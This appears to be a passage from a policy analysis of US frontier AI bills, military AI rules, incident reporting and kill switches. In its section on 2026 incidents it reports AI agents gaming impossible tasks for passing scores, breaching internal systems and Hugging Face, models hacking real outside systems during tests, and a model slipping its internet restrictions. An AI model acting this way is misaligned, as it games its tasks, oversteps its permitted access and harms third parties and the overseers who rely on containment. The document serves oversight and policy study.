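| American AI Security Act | In House committees | Models that Commerce rules define | NSA | Recommendations the developer hasn't met | The developer can deploy after the deadline |
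| FRONTIER Act, July text | In a House committee; revision has no bill text | Over 10^26 operations | Private auditors, licensed for the largest firms | Emergency order | The model goes ahead |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline; text in preparation | Frontier models | Government evaluators | Emergency order | The emergency power goes unused |
| Anthropic's October draft | Shown to lawmakers, not introduced | Frontier models | Self-certified evaluators | Court order | The model goes ahead |
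| Amodei's outline | Essay, 30 November | Frontier models | Independent evaluators | Government block | The wait before use in AI research ends after 60–90 days |
| National AI Charter | Framework, not introduced | AI companies, undefined | New federal authority | Refusal of a charter or product approval | The company can't operate |
| SB 53 | In force | Over 10^26 operations | Mainly the developer | No approval power | The model goes ahead |
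| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Frontier models | Mainly the developer | No approval power | The model goes ahead |
| EU AI Act | Commission powers since August 2026 | Over 10^25 operations, or designated | Developer, then Commission | Commission order | The model goes ahead |
| California proposals | Recommendations | Large frontier developers | State-licensed evaluators | State shutdown order or court | The model goes ahead |

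### Could reviewers keep up?

Developers release models faster than a small office can examine them. Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. If five developers kept up that pace and each review took 30 days, the American AI Security Act would leave the NSA with about 17 reviews in progress at any time, or about 34 with the extension. Testers could examine some variants together, and that was probably an unusually busy month. But the bill also covers substantial modifications, which would add more reviews.

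The FRONTIER Act handles the workload better because verifiers would stay with a company all year instead of starting over at each launch. That helps only if there are enough verifiers, and Wiblin says there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every leading laboratory in depth. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the security clearances to replace government reviews.

A legislature could limit government reviews to models that clearly advance the frontier. It could also charge developers for the reviews, much as Jayapal's proposal would fund a new authority with charter fees.

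### Would the largest companies write the rules?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected to Amodei's outline in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, arguing that companies with armies of lawyers would write the rules and shut out everyone else. The big developers are trying to influence the law. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that on 9 September, OpenAI urged several congressional offices to pass "foundational AI safety legislation".

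The bills differ in how much they would protect those companies from competition. Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up that hadn't trained a frontier model would have no new duties, and only the very largest developers would have to hire verifiers. This objection applies more to the Charter, because a company worth $1 billion would have to win a vote in Congress, and its established competitors could lobby against it.

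Size limits protect small companies but somewhat reduce safety. A developer with $2 billion in revenue could train a very dangerous model and still not need a verifier. This will matter more as training gets cheaper. A capability test could bring such a model under the stricter rules without burdening other small companies.

Anthropic's October draft also suggests that companies may use their influence mainly to make enforcement difficult. Hashim sees it as an attempt at self-protection by a company that a capricious executive had targeted. It also contains security provisions that he prefers to the FRONTIER Act's, so legislators shouldn't reject a clause just because a company wrote it. They can require companies to publish any bill text they give to members, and let competitors and critics respond before the vote.

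### Would a licence restrain speech?

The US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system and held that a censor must bear the burden of proof, act within a short fixed time and get a prompt court decision.

Courts haven't settled whether an AI model counts as speech. In *Bernstein* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was speech and that the government's export licensing rules unlawfully restrained it. The full court then withdrew the ruling so it could rehear the case. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that computer code was speech but upheld a restriction aimed at what the code did. Supporters of AI licensing would make a similar argument, that a rule about whether a model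 can break into a bank's computers concerns what the model does rather than the opinions it expresses.

The objection is probably most serious for open weights, since publishing them closely resembles publishing code. It is weaker for a commercial service that carries out tasks on customers' computers. Courts can also block disclosure rules. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

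The FRONTIER Act's short-term orders, burden of proof on the secretary and judicial review would help it in court. A licence that let officials wait indefinitely would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. But putting the whole burden on the government weakens a licence's main advantage, that it holds back models whose danger is uncertain. One compromise is to require the developer to produce the test results and the government to justify a refusal by a fixed date. The licensing review should also cover only specific abilities, such as hacking or weapons design, because a law that let officials refuse a model for its political answers would deserve to be struck down.

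### How much would review slow useful products?

The American AI Security Act's review could take 60 days. That is longer than six weeks, the minimum time by which Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model to improve security and alignment. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A mandatory review would delay customers' access to a model even if it applied to every American company. But developers already test models before launch, and the government could do much of its review during that time if it received a nearly finished version. The delay would then be shorter than the legal maximum.

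Modifications are harder to regulate. Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak and trains a stronger filter. If the law counts that as a substantial modification, the developer might have to keep the weaker filter in place for two months while the NSA studies the new one. A bill should let developers install safety fixes immediately and require reviewers to test them afterwards. Publishing a model's weights should be reviewed beforehand, because the developer can't reverse it. The July FRONTIER text sensibly lists publication among the changes that may require a fresh risk assessment.

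### Does a high bar for blocking leave danger in place?

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the secretary could block a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk counts only the harm from a single incident. A model that helped criminals carry out 10,000 separate thefts of $200,000 each would cause $2 billion in damage, twice the bill's threshold, without meeting the definition. If the secretary had good reason to worry about a new model but too little evidence to call the risk imminent, the model would stay in use while testers looked for more evidence.

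The best argument for a high bar for blocking models is Le Pogam's other complaint about Amodei's plan, that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control the kill switch. An official with broad power to block models could use it to punish a company or extract promises unrelated to safety. The administration's treatment of Anthropic in June makes this a practical concern.

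A short-term order that requires weaker evidence can address much of this problem. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order is a step toward this, but it still requires a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could let the secretary issue it when a developer has refused access or failed to run an essential test. The order would end as soon as the developer supplied the missing evidence, and a longer order would still require proof of danger. Anthropic's October draft has no such short-term order, so officials would have to take their full case to court while people continued to use the model.

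## Approving military and intelligence uses

When the Pentagon wants to use a frontier model, it usually makes the claims about capability, safety and threat itself. It also buys, tests and operates the system, and it can classify the evidence. A competitor or a government tester may contradict a private developer that exaggerates, but legislators have fewer independent sources for checking the Pentagon's claims.

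One of those places is GAO, which in October 2026 published survey answers from officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of these projects identify targets or process surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials said their teams had found risks in operational use, which at least shows that those teams had looked for them. It is more worrying that three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. The office that teaches staff about those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to show how common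 these problems are.

### What "a human in the loop" means

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", as quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not require this, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

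That policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last publicly updated in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this doesn't require anyone to control the weapon by hand. A commander can decide that a weapon suits the situation, launch it, and let it choose its own targets. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need".

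The directive covers only weapons, and it excludes cyber weapons. It therefore might not apply to a language model used to sort intercepted messages, suggest targets to an officer or break into an enemy's network, although these are some of the most likely uses of a frontier model.

In April 2026 the Pentagon also approved new targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg, which saw the text, reported that it describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The official's assurance may be accurate for current systems, but legislators may learn little from it about the systems they are funding.

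### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with measures that included blacklisting the company. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) calls this treatment of a prominent American technology firm unprecedented.

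The Pentagon reasonably argues that troops can't depend on a tool its maker might restrict in the middle of an operation. Elected officials also have a much better claim than a company's executives to decide how a country fights. On Anthropic's side, a developer may know its model's weaknesses better than the customer, and companies can normally turn down work they consider dangerous. A lawful-use requirement is also a weak limit on autonomous weapons when the main American restriction is a directive the Pentagon can rewrite.

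Even an agreement to ban fully autonomous weapons might not have ended the argument. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because of doctrine and policy alone.

In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related blacklisting order while it considered the company's challenge. These first rulings were provisional, so neither settled whether the government may punish a vendor for insisting on limits. Congress could resolve much of the dispute by writing the limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

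### The June memorandum

On 5 June, President Trump turned the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires them to adopt the most advanced models "without delay" and to buy from several vendors. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that a mission depends on.

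According to Lau and colleagues, many readers took this as aimed at Anthropic. However, the NSA reportedly kept its access to Claude Mythos under a limited waiver. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. They must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum doesn't mention telling Congress.

The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and it calls for rigorous testing. It bars vendors from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from unexpected changes, but it could also delay an urgent fix for a dangerous fault. A committee should ask how quickly officials can approve such a fix. The memorandum's ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" adds little protection, because existing law already prohibits unlawful surveillance.

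Hegseth had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. As of early December, no updated directive appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it. Members of the defence committees can find out which happened, because the law entitles them to notice of any change.

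The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together by October 2027. Officials plan to discuss the command's new powers with Congress by 31 December, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They write in the memo that if Congress doesn't legislate, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress still has some leverage because, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the commander would need Senate confirmation, and some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require a statute.

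### What the Pentagon already has to report

Congress has added a reporting requirement on autonomous weapons to each of the last three annual defence acts. The table is based on the Congressional Research Service's summary and on Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*.

| Defence act | What the defence committees must receive | When | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with reasons | Within 30 days | A change in practice under the same text |
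| Fiscal 2025 | A report on approved and deployed lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 2029 | AI that only recommends targets |
| Fiscal 2026 | Any waiver of the directive, with the reason, the system and the expected duration | Within 30 days | An extension beyond that duration |

The waiver notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. That rule is useful, but a weapon could be used in combat for a month before any member of Congress learns that the Pentagon waived the senior review.

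The fiscal 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. This threshold could exclude a model that helps 40 officers choose targets, even though it would include an office assistant with thousands of users.

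### What this year's defence bill would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would turn much of the directive into law, including the senior reviews. Liang reports that operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon's independent test director would check that the system worked against an enemy trying to defeat it. The department would also have to track failures and near misses.

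The bill would forbid AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets. It would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Liang considers its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

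Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate text doesn't address the directive's existing waiver process, so it is unclear whether officials could still skip the reviews in an emergency. Congress should settle this in the statute, because otherwise the Pentagon will decide the question itself.

The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. A House subcommittee also wrote language on AI that influences decisions about force, including systems that recommend targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That language would help close a gap in the directive, which doesn't cover software that only advises.

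The bill was still unfinished in early December. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identifies the size of the defence budget and the prospect of renewed military action against Iran as the biggest obstacles to passing it. The bill's rules on AI could therefore fail or change at the last minute for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The Raskin–Garcia letter

In October 2026 two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Trump about his use of AI chatbots and the use of AI in military operations. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that they wanted a closed-door briefing by 11 November on vendor contracts, security safeguards, access to data, past incidents, and how the White House keeps records of AI prompts and responses.

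The letter cited three events, and the evidence that AI caused harm is incomplete for all of them.

| Event | What is on the record | What remains an allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Strike on a school in Minab, Iran | The strike killed about 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation | That faulty AI advice contributed |
| Near miss with a misidentified ship | The letter's account | That AI was to blame, and that intercepting the ship could have started a war with China |
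| Trump's reported use of the chatbot Grok | Press reports that he spent hours with it in December 2025 and asked about capturing Venezuela's president | That its answers affected his decision |

Raskin and Garcia worded their central charge about the school conditionally. If the military had killed children on a chatbot's faulty advice, they wrote, "we have a right to know that too". Members who repeat the charge without the "if" would make the same mistake as officials who drop the caveats from an intelligence estimate.

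The request for records may be the most useful part of the letter. If nobody kept the system's output, investigators may be unable to tell whether an officer followed bad advice or ignored good advice. The National Archives tells agencies to keep AI material that they rely on for decisions, but leaves them to judge when they have relied on it. For a strike, a committee should also ask which version of the model the military used, what its test results were, and whether anyone had waived a review.

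Raskin and Garcia could only request a briefing because they are in the minority. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats who will chair committees from January have already promised investigations. Committees that want the Minab records should ask the Pentagon now to preserve them.

### A condition Congress could write

Permission to use "AI for targeting" is too broad to test. Suppose the Pentagon wants a model to analyze drone video and suggest targets, which an officer then accepts or rejects. Testers can measure how often the model mistakes a civilian building for a military one, and how often officers catch the mistake.

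As a hypothetical example, if the model made 200 suggestions a day and 2% were wrong, officers would see four bad suggestions a day. If they caught three, about 30 a month would get through, and the statement "a human approves every strike" would still be true. The test should therefore use ordinary officers under realistic time pressure, since they may catch far fewer mistakes than the developer's staff would.

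A clause for this kind of use, which comes from no current bill, might read:

> (a) The Secretary may use a frontier model to recommend targets only under a written approval that names the model version, the task, the area of operations and the decisions reserved for a person. (b) Before that use begins, the independent test director shall test the model with its intended users and send the results, unedited, to the defence and intelligence committees. (c) The Secretary may waive paragraph (b) for an urgent military need, and shall give the committees the reason within three days. A waiver ends after 30 days, and each extension requires a new notice. (d) Each approval ends after one year, or earlier if the model or its human supervision materially changes.

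Basumallik and colleagues also want the committees to be notified when a waiver lasts longer than expected. They suggest that a detailed law on autonomous weapons expire after one or two years, because its rules may go out of date.

The director should run the test because the command that wants the system has a reason to pass it. The Senate bill would weaken that separation by giving a new robotics command its own authority to conduct operational tests, according to National Law Review. The command's tests could still help improve the system, but they shouldn't replace the director's.

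### Objections about speed and secrecy

The military's main objection, in the words of Hegseth's January memo, is that "speed wins". A unit under drone attack may lose people while officials finish a report, and an enemy may change tactics before testing ends. The targeting doctrine adds that future warfare may move too fast for anything except "completely autonomous systems".

The waiver covers emergencies because it lets the military act first and explain within three days. The Pentagon already accepts temporary approvals for counter-drone equipment. A September memo, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, directs officials to issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests suggest that the risk is manageable, and requires a signed explanation for any refusal. Requiring a signed explanation for a skipped test is no greater burden.

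The claim that future warfare will require full autonomy is a forecast, and it is stronger for some uses than for others. A weapon that has lost contact with its operator can't wait for instructions, but an analyst choosing tomorrow's targets usually has time to check them. Officials should therefore have to explain why a particular task needs full autonomy.

Annual expiry is harder to defend against the objection that it would cause delays. The test director's office has already lost most of its staff, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A working system could lose its approval because nobody was available to retest it. Unless Congress paid for the testers, the military would have a good case for extending approvals indefinitely.

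In 2023 the Pentagon wouldn't discuss its review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). It can argue that a published test report would show an enemy how to fool the system. That is a good reason to put the system's weaknesses in a secret annex, but not to keep them from the committees. The number of waivers and their expiry dates would rarely help an enemy, so the Pentagon could normally publish those.

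### The reported understanding with China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that President Trump and President Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after their talks included the agreement.

Without a text, nobody can tell what "involved" requires. It could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that a commander decides to launch a weapon that selects its own targets. The second meaning might not require either country to change anything. Legislators should ask the administration for the agreed wording, and whether China accepts it, before they rely on the understanding to relax American rules or to claim that China has accepted the same ones.

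## Oversight after approval

Officials approve a model based on what they know at the time, and some of that knowledge soon goes out of date. Developers modify models, and customers find uses that testers never tried. Some failures are too rare to show up in testing but appear once a model does millions of tasks a day.

Even a small trial in real work can reveal new problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company let some staff use a model built for long tasks, they saw kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used those failures to write new tests. Biometric Update reports that Daniel Ho of Stanford has urged lawmakers to pair testing before release with reports of what goes wrong afterwards.

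### The testing incidents of 2026

Several of the year's most serious known incidents happened during testing or training, so a rule that applied only from public release would not have covered them.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. It had accidentally given its agents impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to get a passing score. They also got into a computer cluster inside OpenAI and exposed some of its internal data to the public internet, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Some agents objected on ethical grounds, but others carried on in their place. OpenAI published its account in late August, alongside METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

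Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Someone had accidentally given the models internet access, so they did not technically escape, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The models' instructions described the targets as a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

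In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a similar mistake, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

### Who acts, and where the process breaks

| Step | Who acts | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Developer | Staff see an alert but don't stop the work |
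| Incident report | Developer, to an agency | The company doesn't recognise the incident |
| Investigation | Agency or outside evaluators | The company limits the scope |
| Restriction or withdrawal | Developer, or an agency by order | The law requires proof of a very large danger, or the weights are already public |
| Notice to the legislature | Agency | Members get totals without details |
| Renewal or repeal | Legislature | Nobody schedules a vote |

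OpenAI's process failed at the second step. Its staff noticed and blocked some of the agents' activity in May, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. In early July the agents' heavy use of a shared system caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it didn't know about the agents' message board. OpenAI told the public 56 days after agents first got past its internet controls.

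A reporting deadline might not have helped, because it runs only from when the company realises that it has something to report. If OpenAI had treated its security alert of 27 June as an incident, a 15-day deadline would have required a report by 12 July, a seven-day deadline by 4 July, and the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline by 30 June. The agents attacked Hugging Face over a few days in early July, so only the 72-hour deadline would clearly have required a report before the attack. A law should therefore also require developers to log suspected incidents, including those they dismiss, so that an inspector can check their judgement later.

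According to The Indian Express, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said that outsiders had examined only a small part of the episode, and arguably not the most important part. He was more concerned about the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An agency with subpoena power could get that access without the company's consent.

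### The two incident bills

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsors both of the House's main incident bills, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and, with Democrat Ted Lieu, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The table draws on the text of both bills.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In the Energy and Commerce Committee since 25 June | In the Homeland Security Committee since 23 July |
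| Covers | Models the Commerce Department designates | Costly models that earn their operator at least $500 million a year |
| Report due | Within 7 days, sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Within 15 days |
| Report goes to | Commerce Department | Homeland Security Department |
| Near misses | Covered | Not covered |
| Power to stop a model | No specific power | Slowdown, suspension or shutdown |
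| Notice to Congress | Within 48 hours if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | After an order, with no deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |

California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is at imminent risk, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

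Under the Incident Reporting Act, Commerce would have 48 hours after receiving a report to inform ten people: the two party leaders in each house and the chairs of six committees. The list leaves out the senior minority members of those committees and everyone on the homeland security and armed services committees. For less urgent incidents, the bill sets a 30-day deadline, but read literally it applies only to supplemental reports, so an ordinary first report might never reach Congress. This looks like a drafting error that the committee could easily fix.

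The Act also bars officials from using a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. They could still use the report to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty. The restriction should make companies more candid, but it fits badly with an approval system. If a developer reported breaking a condition of its approval, officials might have to find the same facts elsewhere before they could revoke the approval.

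The Kill Switch Act has the stronger remedy. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and the department would check that it had complied. An appeal would not suspend the order. But the department could act only after deciding that an incident had occurred. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order, so an official could keep a model off the market indefinitely unless a court intervened. The FRONTIER Act's 45- and 90-day limits are better.

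### Would the bills have covered these incidents?

| Incident | AI Incident Reporting Act | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Very likely | Doubtful | Probably |
| Anthropic's four cases | Probably | Doubtful | Depends on training compute |
| Meta's case | Probably | Doubtful | Depends on training compute |
| OpenAI, September training run | Very likely | Doubtful | Possibly |

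These answers assume that the bills were in force and that Commerce had designated the models. The Incident Reporting Act covers a model that tries to get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access. It excludes such behaviour only if it was caused solely by an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in deployment. OpenAI would have struggled to use this exclusion because it was testing hacking, not whether its agents would attack another company. Anthropic could have argued that the exclusion applied because it had asked for the hacking. But a separate clause covers dangerous hacking ability and has no exclusion for tests.

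The Kill Switch Act applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and under the bill it takes place in a "controlled environment". A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the internet. The company would reply that the agents were still in "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Broadband Breakfast also notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the breach involved an unreleased model. Legislators could close most of this gap with one sentence applying the bill whenever a model affects a system outside the test, whether or not the developer has released it.

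The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER bill would require developers to report any "loss of control", including during internal use. The bill doesn't define that phrase, and it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. If the models in the four cases were among them, the bill would not have required Anthropic to report any of the cases.

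*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four reporting triggers don't require any harm, but the government can act only on much larger dangers. Congress would also learn little from the reports, because it would receive only anonymised yearly totals, starting in 2028. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing in August to add rules on containing models.

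### OpenAI's pauses and its 35-second stop

OpenAI first paused some training for safety reasons in August, for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a new rule from that time, under which staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system detected the breach and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff shut the run down by hand about 2.5 hours later, after what OpenAI called "confusion" over whether to stop it. The written rule had been in place for about a month.

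OpenAI's safety case for the training had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The company abandoned that model and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October without live internet access.

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system from which every research job must get permission before a model produces more output. If someone cancels the permission, output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). The design is sensible because it doesn't rely on the job to shut itself down. But the 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order to cancel, and in September most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. A monitor can now send the order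 itself, which should help if OpenAI lets it do so without waiting for a person.

Outsiders currently have only OpenAI's word for the 35 seconds. The company has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes. With access, an inspector could check some of the claims:

- To test the speed, the inspector could choose running jobs at random, order them to stop and time the result. By the rule of three, 300 successful stops would support a failure rate under 1%.
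- To look for jobs that bypass Control Room, the inspector could compare its records with the company's records of computing use. This would miss any computers the company hadn't declared.
- To see whether people give the order in time, the inspector could read the log of past alerts. This is the most useful check, because it covers the step that failed in September.

The pause is harder to confirm after the fact. Computing records could show that particular jobs stopped, but low electricity use would not be a reliable sign of a pause, because the same chips may have been doing permitted work.

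### Protecting employees who contradict a report

A developer writes its own incident reports, and an agency may not know what to ask about, but employees often do. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". One of them, Mikita Balesni, denied sharing company secrets and wrote that he learned in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that the three warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and no neutral body is currently required to find out.

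The problem is older than these firings. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reported that current and former OpenAI staff complained in 2024 that people who spoke out could lose their shares in the company.

The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have barred retaliation against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no such section. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel that anyone, including an employee, can use, but officials wouldn't have to read the submissions. A separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in a House committee since May 2025 without a vote.

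Companies reasonably worry that employees could leak real secrets or misunderstand what they saw. Congress could protect disclosures to the agency, congressional committees and approved outside evaluators, while leaving companies free to punish leaks to competitors. Including the evaluators matters because a law that protected only reports to officials might not have helped Balesni.

### When a decision should return to the legislature

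Congress can't reconsider a law after every incident. METR's May report alone documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A sunset clause guarantees an eventual review, but some events should trigger one sooner. Those triggers should be facts that an outsider can check, because an official who decides which incidents are "serious" can avoid a review by classifying none of them that way.

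Four events would justify a committee hearing within 30 days, with the logs available to members in private:

- A model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, at any stage from training onwards.
- An important assumption in a safety case turns out to be false.
- An employee, evaluator or inspector shows that an incident report left out a material fact.
- A developer fails an unannounced test of its ability to stop a model.

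A vote makes sense in two rarer situations. Officials may want to restore a use that has already caused deaths or damage above a limit set in law, and that use should stay suspended unless the legislature votes to restore it. They may also want to keep an emergency restriction beyond 180 days. Without a vote, the restriction should end, though officials could issue a new one on fresh evidence.

The law should also let a committee's senior minority member demand the hearing once a trigger occurs. After the Hugging Face breach, Casar and his colleagues could only ask the speaker to schedule one.
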